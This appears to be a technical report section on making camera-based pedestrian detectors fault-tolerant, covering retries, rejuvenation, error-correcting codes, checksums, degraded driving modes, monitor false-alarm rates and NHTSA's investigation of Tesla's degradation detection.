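A second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of its errors at nearly the same point. A different model caught far more of them, but partly because it disagreed more often overall. With thresholds adjusted so that both checks accepted 93.1% of GPT-6.1's answers, the different model caught 9 of the 23 errors and the second call caught 6. That advantage is much smaller, and it is based on only 23 errors.

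Shi and colleagues also measured missed objects, a failure closer to missing a pedestrian. On images such as shop shelves, aerial photographs and document pages, 76% to 99% of a model's misses recurred in every repeated call. On three data sets, a single call to one of the other two models found only 0.7% to 9% of the objects that GPT-6.1 missed in all three calls, and on document pages it found 18% to 26%. GPT-6.1 found the most objects of the three models, so the others had little to add. The advantage of switching models in the click tasks therefore does not carry over to objects that the strongest model misses.

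Their model of repeated reporting shows why an average miss rate is a poor predictor of how much retries will help. If a detector reports an object with probability q on each call, it misses the object in all K calls with probability (1 − q)^K. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians on average. Three tries reduce the misses to 0.1% if q is 0.9 for every pedestrian, but leave them at 10% if q is 0 for one pedestrian in ten and 1 for the rest.

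Repetition works better against false reports that vary from call to call. In a worked example, Shi and colleagues assume 20 real objects that the model always reports and 80 possible false ones that it reports with probability 0.2 each. On average, a single call then contains 16 false reports, but only 0.64 appear in all of three calls. Requiring agreement between runs of a pedestrian detector could similarly reduce ghost braking, but it would also discard detections of a real person whom one of the runs missed.

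When a defect in a response, such as many repeated coordinates, had already recurred once, changing the request cleared it in 58.8% of cases, compared with 14.7% for resending the same request.

These percentages do not transfer directly to a pedestrian detector, since the images were stills and none showed a road scene. A deterministic detector repeats all of its recognition errors when rerun on the same stored image, but it may repeat fewer on a later frame because the person and the car have moved. A team can measure this on recorded drives by counting how many of the pedestrians missed in one frame are still missed one, five and ten frames later.

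A developer can also change the model and the input together. The University of Tsukuba, summarising Machida's research on two-version systems, describes this as the most stable way to improve reliability under commonly assumed conditions. Machida's example used two small networks with original and noisy digits. The six possible pairings gave wrong outputs for 0.33% to 0.84% of inputs, so the choice of pairing mattered, though the task was again an easy one.

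### Acceptance tests for perception

A recovery block switches to its alternate only when the acceptance test rejects the primary's result. For many programs the test is much simpler than the routine. To check a sorted list, for example, it is enough to confirm that the items are in order and that none has been lost. A complete test of a pedestrian list would have to confirm that nobody is missing, which means finding everyone in the image. Developers have to settle for partial tests:

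| Test | Reason for rejecting the list | Errors it can expose | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical size | A box implies a person more than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall | Some false positives | All misses, and false positives of normal size |
| Context | A "pedestrian" is standing inside a shop window | Mannequins and similar false positives | All misses |
| Track continuity | A known pedestrian vanishes in open view | Misses after a first detection | People the detector has never found |
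| Range data | A solid object in the car's path has no box | Misses, including first appearances | People the range sensor also misses |

The size test needs the object's distance. If a box is h pixels tall, the object is Z metres away and the camera's focal length is f pixels, the object's height is approximately hZ/f. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 150-pixel box at 20 metres implies a height of 3 metres, so the test rejects it. A 20% error in the distance produces a 20% error in the height. If the distance also comes from the camera image, one mistake can corrupt both the box and the test.

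Range data offer the best protection against misses. Salay and Czarnecki point out that developers can precisely specify and program a requirement to detect obstacles within 10 metres, and that detecting every obstacle includes detecting every pedestrian. A lidar-based test will also reject lists because of bins and posts, but the car should avoid those too. Because the test is a second perception channel, developers also need evidence that it is independent of the camera.

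The test limits what even an excellent alternate can achieve. Let p be the primary's miss rate, c the share of its misses that the test catches, and a the probability that the alternate also misses the person in those cases. If the test never rejects a correct list, the remaining miss rate is:

p · [(1 − c) + c · a]

With p at 7%, c at 50% and a at 40%, the block still misses 4.9% of pedestrians. A perfect alternate would reduce this only to 3.5%, because half of the primary's misses pass the test and never reach the alternate.

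### Rejuvenation

Rejuvenation reloads software periodically, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. For a learned detector, this means replacing the running copy with a clean one from protected memory. Reloading can repair flipped weight bits and corrupted memory, and undo some effects of a cyberattack on the software that runs the model, but it cannot make up for gaps in the training data.

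In *Enhancing the Reliability of Perception Systems using N-version Programming and Rejuvenation* (2023), Júlio Mendonça, Fumio Machida and Marcus Völp studied rejuvenation, or reloading models, in perception systems that run several models and combine their outputs by voting. They described each model as healthy, compromised (running but less accurate) or non-operational. They calculated a reliability gain of more than 13%, but they compared six models with rejuvenation against four without it, so the two extra models may account for some of the gain.

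A later study isolates the effect better. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) trained three networks on German traffic signs and damaged each by changing one weight at random, which lowered their average accuracy from 94% to 76%. They then calculated long-run reliability, assuming that a model becomes compromised after about 25 minutes on average and that the system reloads one randomly chosen model every five minutes. This reloading, called rejuvenation, raised the calculated reliability from 0.903 to 0.953 for three models and from 0.848 to 0.920 for a single model.

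In a driving simulator, Wen and colleagues ran three sizes of the YOLOv5 object detector on eight routes, five times each. With rejuvenation by reloading every three seconds, the car had no collisions in 40 runs. Without rejuvenation, it collided in 33. On the one route where they varied the interval, collisions rose from none in five runs at three seconds to one at five seconds, two at seven and three at nine.

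The simulator result shows that reloading can repair damaged weights before they cause a crash, but it gives no accident rate for real cars. The runs lasted only about 30 seconds, so the researchers let a model become compromised after eight seconds on average, about 190 times as fast as in the traffic-sign calculation. They injected the weight faults artificially and looked mainly at collisions between vehicles rather than collisions with pedestrians. The study also assumes that the voter and the reloading mechanism never fail.

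Each reload took half a second on average, and a model cannot process images during that time. At 50 km/h, a car with only one detector would travel about 7 metres without pedestrian detection, so rejuvenation while driving requires another channel to cover the gap. If one of three models is chosen at random and reloaded every five minutes, each model runs for 15 minutes on average between reloads. Checking the stored weights for changed bits can trigger a reload much sooner, but it does not detect process faults that leave the weights intact.

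### Tracking as forward recovery

A tracker estimates each pedestrian's position and velocity and predicts where the person will be in the next frame. If the detector finds someone near that point, the tracker updates its estimate. If not, the tracker can keep the person on its list of pedestrians at the predicted position for a limited number of frames. This is forward recovery, because the system continues from a new estimate instead of rerunning the detector or restoring an old list.

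If a detector processes ten images a second and loses a pedestrian for five frames, the tracker has to predict the pedestrian's position for half a second. In that time a car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres and a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 metres. If the person turns round at the start of the gap, the prediction is 1.4 metres out by the end, which is enough to place them in the car's path when they have already stepped back onto the kerb. Letting the tracker predict for longer covers longer misses but also keeps ghost objects and outdated positions on its list.

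Trackers often wait for several detections before they report a new object, so that brief false positives don't trigger the brakes. At ten images a second, waiting for three consecutive frames adds 200 milliseconds after the first detection, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and would have stopped just short of a pedestrian without the wait, it instead hits them at about 24 km/h. By the injury formula in *HABIT*, the probability of a serious injury at that speed is about 22%. At 30 images a second, the wait falls to 67 milliseconds, the distance to 0.9 metres, the impact speed to 14 km/h and the probability of a serious injury to about 11%.

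The developer can shorten the wait for objects that are already close, or skip the wait when lidar or radar confirms something solid at the same place. Neither measure helps with a person the detector has never found, because the tracker has no position to predict from.

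## Error-correcting codes for weights, data and class labels

Engineers use "error correction" for two techniques. One adds check bits to stored or transmitted data, so a system can restore a flipped bit in a weight file or a camera image. The other gives each class label a longer code than it needs and trains one classifier per bit, so the system can still reach the right label when one classifier is wrong. The ISO 26262 entry "correcting codes for data" describes check bits. Codes for labels are closer to redundancy, because they combine the answers of several classifiers.

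### Parity and Hamming distance

The simplest check is a parity bit, which makes the number of ones in a group of bits even. A single flipped bit makes the number odd, which reveals the error but not its position. Two flipped bits make the number even again, so the check misses them.

The Hamming distance between two bit strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. If any two valid codewords differ in at least d positions, the code can detect up to d − 1 flipped bits, or correct up to (d − 1)/2 of them, rounded down. A parity bit gives a minimum distance of 2, so it can detect one flipped bit but cannot correct it.

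A Hamming code with four data bits and three parity bits has a distance of 3 and corrects one error. The parity bits sit in positions 1, 2 and 4, and each makes one group even:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The data 1011 become the codeword 0110011. If bit 5 flips, the memory holds 0110111, and checks 1 and 4 fail. The sum of their numbers, 5, is the position of the error, so the decoder flips that bit back. This works for any single error because every position belongs to a different combination of checks.

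If bits 5 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 2 fail, and the decoder wrongly flips bit 3, leaving three wrong bits. An eighth bit, a parity bit over the whole codeword, prevents this by raising the distance to 4. A single error makes the overall parity odd, while a double error leaves it even but makes other checks fail. This is called single-error correction and double-error detection (SECDED). Counting failed checks is not enough to tell single errors from double errors. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) describes two failed parity checks as the sign of a double error, but flipping bit 5 alone also makes two checks fail.

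### What one flipped bit can do

A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its size is 2^(E − 127) times a number between 1 and 2, where E is the stored exponent. For a weight of 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit changes E to 254 and the weight to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. The top exponent bit is 0 in any number smaller than 2, which includes most weights, so flipping it usually makes the weight enormous. By contrast, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RangeGuard* that a flip in the fraction changes a number by at most half its size.

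Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate values of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They used a 16-bit number format with the same exponent range as 32-bit floating point and did 100 runs at each error rate. Accuracy was stable at rates up to one flip per billion bits. It collapsed in some runs at one flip per 100 million bits, and in most runs at one per 10 million.

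Many deployed networks store weights as 8-bit integers, so a single bit flip can move a weight by at most half its range. Ma and Bloom (2026) note in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* that integer storage removes most of the catastrophic exponent errors, but that each remaining bit matters more.

The effect of bit flips on a car depends heavily on which bits flip and when. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, corrupted two weight bits at a time in the network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and tested it in a driving simulator. With randomly chosen bits and times, the car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of runs and never collided. When they flipped the most harmful bits they could find at dangerous moments, the car came too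 close in 42% of runs and hit the vehicle ahead in 24.5%. The random flips affected only sign bits, which cannot make a weight enormous, so the 0.5% figure may be too low for random flips in general.

Zhao and colleagues used double bit flips because SECDED cannot correct them. It can still detect them, but in the experiment the corrupted weights stayed in use. In a real car, the memory's error report should trigger a response, such as reloading the weights or no longer relying on the camera.

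### Memory codes and cheaper protection for weights

Graphics processors (GPUs) typically have 16 check bits for every 256 data bits, an overhead of 6.25%. According to Ko and colleagues, a SECDED code of this size corrects every single-bit error, detects every double-bit error and flags about 99.6% of larger ones. One defective driver circuit in a memory chip can corrupt 32 neighbouring bits. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run on 16,384 GPUs at Meta that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times, or once per 295,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, a million cars driven for an hour a day would have about three interruptions a day, although a car's memory is smaller and usually of another type.

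Camera images need less protection than weights, because the system can drop a damaged frame and wait for the next one. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lists protecting data and parameters among the ways to make AI components more reliable.

Since most flips do little harm, researchers have looked for codes with less overhead that concentrate on the harmful ones. Ko and colleagues keep the 16 check bits but use them to protect the range each number lies in rather than its exact bits. If a flip moves a number out of its range, the decoder replaces it with a typical value from the correct range. The same check bits can then approximately repair two completely corrupted 32-bit numbers.

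In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) measure which layers are most sensitive to bit flips and protect only the top bits of the weights in those layers. They store the check bits in the lowest bits of the weights in less sensitive layers, so the check bits need no separate storage. Their stronger code corrects up to 12 errors in a 127-bit codeword.

Ma and Bloom correct weights without an error-correcting code. They train a network so that the weights in each row follow a few fixed patterns, and their software replaces any weight that clearly breaks these patterns.

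| Protection | Injected faults | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range codes (Ko and colleagues) | Single and clustered flips in ResNet-50 | Accuracy near normal up to one flip in 10 million bits; without protection, it fell sharply at about one in 100 million | No extra storage; 0.008% lower throughput in a GPU simulation |
| Hidden check bits (Rahaman and colleagues) | Random flips in the protected layers of an 8-bit ResNet-50 | Accuracy of 82.7% with 1% of bits flipped, 82.4% with 6% and 80.9% with 12% | No extra storage; a hardware checker adds 0.41% to chip area |
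| Pattern repair (Ma and Bloom) | Bursts of flips in six 8-bit networks that predict numbers | 2.04 times as long between reloads before prediction error rose by 5%, compared with 1.62 times for SECDED | Special training and extra computation at run time |

An error rate of 12% is far above that of ordinary memory and matters mainly for chips that run at reduced voltage to save power. The result also depends on where the errors fall. Rahaman and colleagues injected them only into the protected layers, about 40% of this network, so the hidden check bits stayed intact. In some of their tests on language models, the layers with errors held some of the check bits, and one model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 77.9% to 51.9% with 6% of bits flipped. Their hardware checker only detects errors, and software has to correct them.

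None of the three studies tested a pedestrian detector. A team that wants to rely on such a method should repeat the fault injection on its own network and count missed pedestrians, because average accuracy can stay high even when the network misses some.

### Limits on activation values

A range limit reduces the damage once a corrupted weight has entered the calculation. The developer records the largest output that each layer produces on training images, and the running network clips any larger output, such as 10^38, to that maximum.

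*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that clipping can add almost no protection to networks that calculate only with integers, because each layer already clips its output to the 8-bit range. Ma and Bloom add that clipping suits classifiers better than networks that predict quantities. A pedestrian detector does both jobs, since it outputs a confidence score and box coordinates. After clipping, it might still recognise a person but put the box in the wrong place, so the developer should log clipped values as possible signs of a fault.

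### Checksums on matrix products

Memory codes do not detect arithmetic errors. If a faulty multiplier returns a wrong number, the memory stores it with valid check bits. Algorithm-based fault tolerance detects such errors with checksums on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation.

Let A hold a layer's inputs, B its weights and C = AB the result, and let e be a column of ones. The row sums of C must then equal A multiplied by the row sums of B:

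Ce = A(Be)

For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with row sums 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them also gives 41 and 93. If a flipped bit turns the 22 into 54, the first row of C adds up to 73 instead of 41, and the difference of 32 reveals the error.

A second checksum, which multiplies each column by its position, can locate the error. In the example, this sum rises by 64 in the first row, from 63 to 127. Dividing 64 by the change in the first checksum, 32, gives 2, so the error is in column 2. *V-ABFT* (2026) uses this method and assumes at most one error per row. For matrices with n rows and columns, the checksums take on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for the multiplication.

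In *Repair Brain Damage*, Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026) build a similar check into the weights. In their example, the last row of a weight matrix is the negative of the sum of the other rows, so the layer's outputs must add up to zero before the bias and activation function are applied. With more constraints of this kind, their method can also identify which weights are wrong, but this requires solving an optimisation problem.

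With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sides of the comparison differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the developer needs a threshold that ignores rounding but still catches faults. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set this threshold for 16-bit numbers to give about one false alarm per million multiplications. The check caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits and none of 600 flips in the lowest fraction bits. The missed fraction flips changed a number by at most about 3%, so many would do little harm, but the missed exponent flips are more serious.

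Checksums do worse on real defects. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) tested a checksum on machines known to be faulty, and it flagged few or no errors on all but one of them. Khosla's injected flips are therefore a poor guide to how many real faults a checksum would catch.

Integer arithmetic has no rounding, so the comparison can be exact. Simple checksums still miss some errors. For instance, if the same error is added at two opposite corners of a rectangle in C and subtracted at the other two, every row and column sum stays the same. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, address this by using random checksum weights instead of ones. Their check detected all 560 injected error patterns in 8-bit multiplications, including those designed to cancel.

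The check takes less time relative to the multiplication as the matrices grow. It took three times as long as the multiplication for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, 49% as long for 16,384, and 11% as long for 65,536. A simpler checksum built into the multiplication added no measurable time. Recomputing the product was always faster than repairing it, so recomputing is the natural response when a check fails in a pedestrian detector.

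Developers can reduce the overhead by checking only some of the multiplications, as *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) proposes, or by ignoring small errors. *ReaLM* (2025) argues that exact checks cause unnecessary recomputation because neural networks tolerate many small errors. For a safety function, a developer would have to show that the ignored errors cannot together cause the system to miss a pedestrian.

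### Output codes for class labels

Memory codes and checksums can at best restore a network to its trained state. They don't help if the trained network fails to detect people lying on the road. Error-correcting output codes address errors in the classification itself. Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, gave each class a codeword and trained a binary classifier for each bit. The system assigns an input to the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted bits by Hamming distance. This improved accuracy for decision trees and neural networks on a wide range of tasks.

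A code for four road-scene classes could look like this:

| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each column is a different yes-or-no question. Bit 1 separates pedestrians from everything else, while bit 5 separates pedestrians and cyclists from vehicles and background. Any two codewords differ in exactly four positions, so the code corrects one wrong bit.

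If the camera image shows a pedestrian and only the classifier for bit 5 is wrong, the output is 1111011. This string differs from the codeword for pedestrian in 1 bit, from those for vehicle and background in 3, and from the one for cyclist in 5, so the system still outputs "pedestrian". With two wrong bits, 15 of the 21 possible pairs produce a tie between pedestrian and another class, and the other six still decode to pedestrian. The car can treat a tie as a possible pedestrian.

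If each classifier is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of two or more wrong bits is:

1 − 0.98⁷ − 7 × 0.02 × 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.79%

This figure holds only if the seven classifiers err independently, which is unlikely when they share features. In a deep network, they are often outputs of the same final layer, so they all rely on the same earlier layers. Suppose those layers fail to extract anything useful from 2% of images, for example because a person in dark clothes blends into the night. On those images, each bit is no better than a coin toss. If the bits err independently at about 1% on the other images, each classifier is still wrong about 2% of the time overall. But the probability of two or more wrong bits rises to about 2.1%, more than two and a half times the independent figure.

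Shared features can also cause errors that the code cannot detect. If the shared layers produce features for the person that resemble those of background, the outputs may be 0101010, the exact codeword for background. Four bits are then wrong, but the distance to the nearest codeword is zero. Training separate networks for the bits reduces this risk but takes up to seven times as much computation, and the networks can still share gaps in their training data.

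### Output codes in deep networks

Much of the later research on output codes concerns adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a classifier fail. Researchers hope that output codes will force an attacker to flip several bits at once to change the label. Verma and Swami claimed in 2019 that the codes made deep networks more robust in this way. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reported further gains from making the binary classifiers more diverse. Under attack, the more diverse classifiers were up to 14.8 percentage points more accurate than Verma and Swami's method on handwritten digits, and up to 17.4 points more accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Adding the code to adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images, gained about 18 points over adversarial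 training alone.

These gains appeared in tests with well-known attacks that were not designed for output codes. *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020) developed an attack for networks with several binary outputs and found that small changes to an image could fool coded networks fairly easily, often with high confidence in the wrong class. An attacker who knows the code can push all the bits towards another class's codeword at once. Shared features cause similar simultaneous errors by accident. Researchers are still developing the idea, for instance by learning the codewords in *Contrastive ECOC* (2025), but a safety case should rely on an output code for protection against attacks only if the developer has tested it with attacks designed for that code.

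Output codes may also correct some hardware errors. The analysis in *HiER-BLS* (2026) implies that a weight error changes the label only if it pushes the outputs past the boundary between two codewords. Lu and colleagues consider this protection limited, because weight errors can build up through the network before the code at the last layer takes effect.

An output code offers little new for a detector that only separates pedestrians from background. Two classes can be divided in only one way, so every classifier learns the same division, and picking the nearest codeword amounts to a majority vote.

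## Graceful degradation when perception becomes unreliable

Retries, alternates and correcting codes are all ways to recover the right answer. In thick fog that may be impossible, because the camera image does not show the pedestrian. Graceful degradation changes how the car drives, for example by slowing it until it can stop within the distance the camera still covers. The designer has to decide in advance what the car gives up, and the car has to detect in time that its perception has become unreliable.

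### Designing the degraded modes

The design takes five steps:

1. Rank the functions by how much safety depends on them.
2. Define degraded modes that give up the lowest-ranked functions first.
3. Set a trigger for each mode.
4. Define the transition into each mode and its time limit.
5. Define the conditions for returning to normal.

The pedestrian detector's most important function is finding anything solid in the car's path. Recognising that the object is a person comes next, then predicting whether the person will cross. The car gives up speed and comfort first because they matter least.

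The permitted speed follows from the range d at which the detector still finds people reliably. If the system takes t seconds to react and the car brakes at a, the speed v must satisfy:

v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s² on a wet road, a range of 30 metres allows 54 km/h and a range of 15 metres allows 36 km/h. The car can estimate its range from how far away the camera first finds objects that the lidar has already located. A set of modes for an automated car in a city might then look like this, with figures chosen for illustration:

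| Mode | Behaviour | Trigger | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operation | Up to 54 km/h, normal gaps | None | None |
| Reduced speed | Up to 36 km/h, wider gaps to people and parked cars | Range below 30 metres | Range above 35 metres for 30 seconds |
| Conservative fallback | Up to 20 km/h, any solid object near the path counts as a pedestrian | Range below 15 metres, or implausible detector output | Range above 20 metres and plausible output for 60 seconds |
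| Handover | Fallback continues while the car asks the driver to take over | Fallback lasts longer than a minute | Driver switches the automation on again |
| Minimal risk condition | Car stops, outside the traffic lane if possible | Nobody takes over, or the lidar fails too | Self-test and approval by a person |

The transition needs a time limit because, until it ends, the car is moving too fast for what it can perceive. Slowing from 54 to 36 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds and about 31 metres. If the range has already dropped to 15 metres, the car cannot stop in time for a person who comes into view while it is still slowing. Braking at 5 m/s² would take one second and 12.5 metres, but could surprise the driver behind. In fog that thickens gradually, the car can start slowing early. A car leaving a tunnel into low sun may lose most of its range within a second, so the designer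 might make it slow down before the exit.

Handover takes even longer. A driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel travels 75 metres at 54 km/h, two and a half times the range that was just sufficient at that speed. The car therefore has to slow down before or while it requests a handover. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so it goes from the fallback to the minimal risk condition.

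The condition for returning to normal operation must be stricter than the one for entering the degraded mode, or the car will switch back and forth. Suppose a monitor flags each image in real fog with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. If one clear reading were enough to restore full speed, the car would leave the degraded mode after ten images on average, or one second at ten images a second. Under the same assumption, requiring 20 clear readings in a row practically rules out leaving the mode while still in fog. In practice, a gap in the fog or a dark background can produce clear readings for several seconds, so the readings are not independent and the table uses much longer periods.

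### Triggers and their blind spots

The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 listed six ways to detect errors in software: range checks, plausibility checks, detection of data errors, external monitoring, control flow monitoring and diverse software. Salay and Czarnecki judged that range checks and control flow monitoring work for an ML component as they do for any other software. Plausibility checks, detection of data errors and external monitors depend on a partial specification and cannot detect errors that the specification does not cover.

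A partial specification can also include a precondition, which describes the inputs the detector is meant to handle, such as images with a minimum brightness. If an image violates the precondition, the monitor should treat any output as unreliable. Salay and Czarnecki describe a fail-safe design in which a monitor developed to a high ASIL checks such conditions while the car is driving. If a condition is not met, the monitor switches the function off and brings the system to a safe state.

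For the pedestrian detector, five kinds of trigger are available:

| Trigger | What it reacts to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility check | Output that breaks a rule, such as a person who vanishes in open view | Wrong output that looks reasonable |
| Confidence score | Detections the model is unsure about | Confident errors, and people without a box |
| Unfamiliarity score | Images unlike the training data | Errors on images that look familiar |
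| Sensor-health check | A dirty lens, glare, dropped frames | People the model overlooks in a clear image |
| Disagreement between models | Errors that only some of the models make | Errors that all the models share |

Plausibility checks are the acceptance tests of a recovery block, but when one fails, the system changes how the car drives instead of running an alternate detector. The system can also do both, starting the alternate and slowing the car until the alternate's output has proved stable.

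### Confidence scores and calibration

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 associates graceful degradation with lowered certainty of an AI output. This is a natural choice because most detectors already give each bounding box a confidence score, but it works only if the score falls when the detector becomes unreliable.

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a pedestrian. To measure this, developers sort the boxes into bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

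ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b, N is the total number of boxes, acc(b) is the share of boxes in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is their average score.

A detector can have a low ECE overall and still be dangerously overconfident in some conditions. Suppose a test set contains 900 daytime boxes and 100 night-time boxes, all with a score of 0.9. If 855 of the daytime boxes and 45 of the night-time boxes are correct, then 900 of the 1,000 are correct and the ECE is zero, even though the detector is wrong on 55% of the night-time boxes. A developer who wants to use confidence as a trigger should therefore measure calibration separately for night, rain, glare and other difficult conditions.

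Classifiers can also be confidently wrong about inputs unlike anything in the training set. A network that chooses between "pedestrian" and "background" typically converts a raw score z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A raw score z of 2 gives 88% confidence, 4 gives 98% and 8 gives 99.97%. In a linear classifier, z grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary between the classes. An image can lie far from both the boundary and every training example, and the classifier then labels it with near certainty without any similar examples to support the label. Salay and Czarnecki note that distance from the boundary is a less reliable measure of confidence for rarer inputs. They suggest Bayesian learning, which accounts for uncertainty in the trained weights. Such methods can flag more of the doubtful outputs, but they don't guarantee that a confident output is right.

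Missed pedestrians are a more basic problem, because a person without a bounding box has no confidence score. If a detector reports three people with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, the average is 0.78. If fog then hides the third person, the average rises to 0.93, and a trigger based on average confidence becomes less likely to fire even though detection has become worse. Keeping boxes with very low scores helps a little, but the detector may not produce a box for that person.

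Images on which the detector had low confidence can help developers improve it later. Salay and Czarnecki propose collecting these images for offline analysis and adding data where the data set is weak. This collection contains few errors that the detector made with high confidence, so developers need another source for those, such as frames in which the lidar found an object and the camera did not.

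### Unfamiliar images and impaired sensors

An unfamiliarity detector compares the image with the training data instead of using the classifier's confidence. One method measures the distance between the image's internal features and those of the training images. Another trains a network to compress and reconstruct ordinary road images, on the assumption that it will reconstruct unusual ones badly. SMIRK's safety cage is a detector of this kind.

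These methods find images that look unusual, which is only loosely related to whether the pedestrian detector gets them wrong. A new billboard may raise the score without affecting the detector, while a person in dark clothes on an ordinary street at dusk may not raise it. A pedestrian who measures 30 by 75 pixels takes up about 0.1% of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, so a score for the whole image barely changes if that person is in a wheelchair or carrying a ladder. Scoring each region separately is more sensitive but gives the monitor many more chances to raise a false alarm.

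Sensor-health checks test for causes of unreliable perception, such as dirt on the lens, saturated pixels, loss of contrast or missing frames. They are better suited to fog and glare than confidence scores are, because they don't depend on the detector finding a person. The threshold is difficult to set because a smooth grey patch may be fog or a concrete wall, and the same loss of contrast can be harmless at 20 km/h and dangerous at 100 km/h. A check that is itself a trained model also needs enough examples of fog, dust and low sun, and it can fail in conditions missing from its training data.

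### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if real degradation is rare. Suppose a car drives 100,000 one-minute segments, and perception is degraded in 100 of them. The monitor detects 90% of the degraded segments and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
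| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. In general, if π is the share of degraded segments, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The designer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.09% to make half of the alarms real at the same detection rate. Adding triggers increases the number of false alarms if any one trigger can raise the alarm. Five independent triggers with a false-alarm rate of 1% each would together raise about 4,900 false alarms in the same drive.

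The harm from a false alarm depends on how the car responds. In the example, the car gets a false alarm about every 100 minutes. Slowing down slightly for a minute each time would annoy the passengers but do little harm, while stopping on a motorway that often would be dangerous. The designer can therefore use a sensitive threshold for the reduced-speed mode and require stronger evidence before stopping the car.

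Requiring two alarms in a row also reduces false alarms. If the two readings were independent, the monitor would raise about 10 false alarms instead of 999, and 89% of alarms would be real. But it would miss 19 degraded segments instead of 10, and it would react later. Readings a fraction of a second apart are far from independent, so the actual gain is smaller.

Other information can raise the base rate. If a weather service reports fog, and perception is degraded in 10% of segments in fog, 91% of the same monitor's alarms are real. The car could act on a weaker sign in fog than in clear weather, if the report is correct and recent.

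### Tesla's degradation detection system

A US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), concerns a monitor of this kind. FSD uses only cameras to detect vehicles, pedestrians and the road. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust is impairing the cameras and to warn the driver.

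NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By the time it closed that stage in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

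A last-moment warning is of little use to a driver. At 108 km/h, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 165 metres to stop, so the warning has to come at least 5.5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. NHTSA later wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. It later concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

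On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and added six recent incidents for review. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first stage. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

NHTSA's questions to Tesla in July 2026 amount to a checklist for a degraded mode. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, how long after the alert it disengages, and whether the car brakes or slows in the meantime. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise and how many correct and false alarms it produced on test data that include fog, glare and dust.

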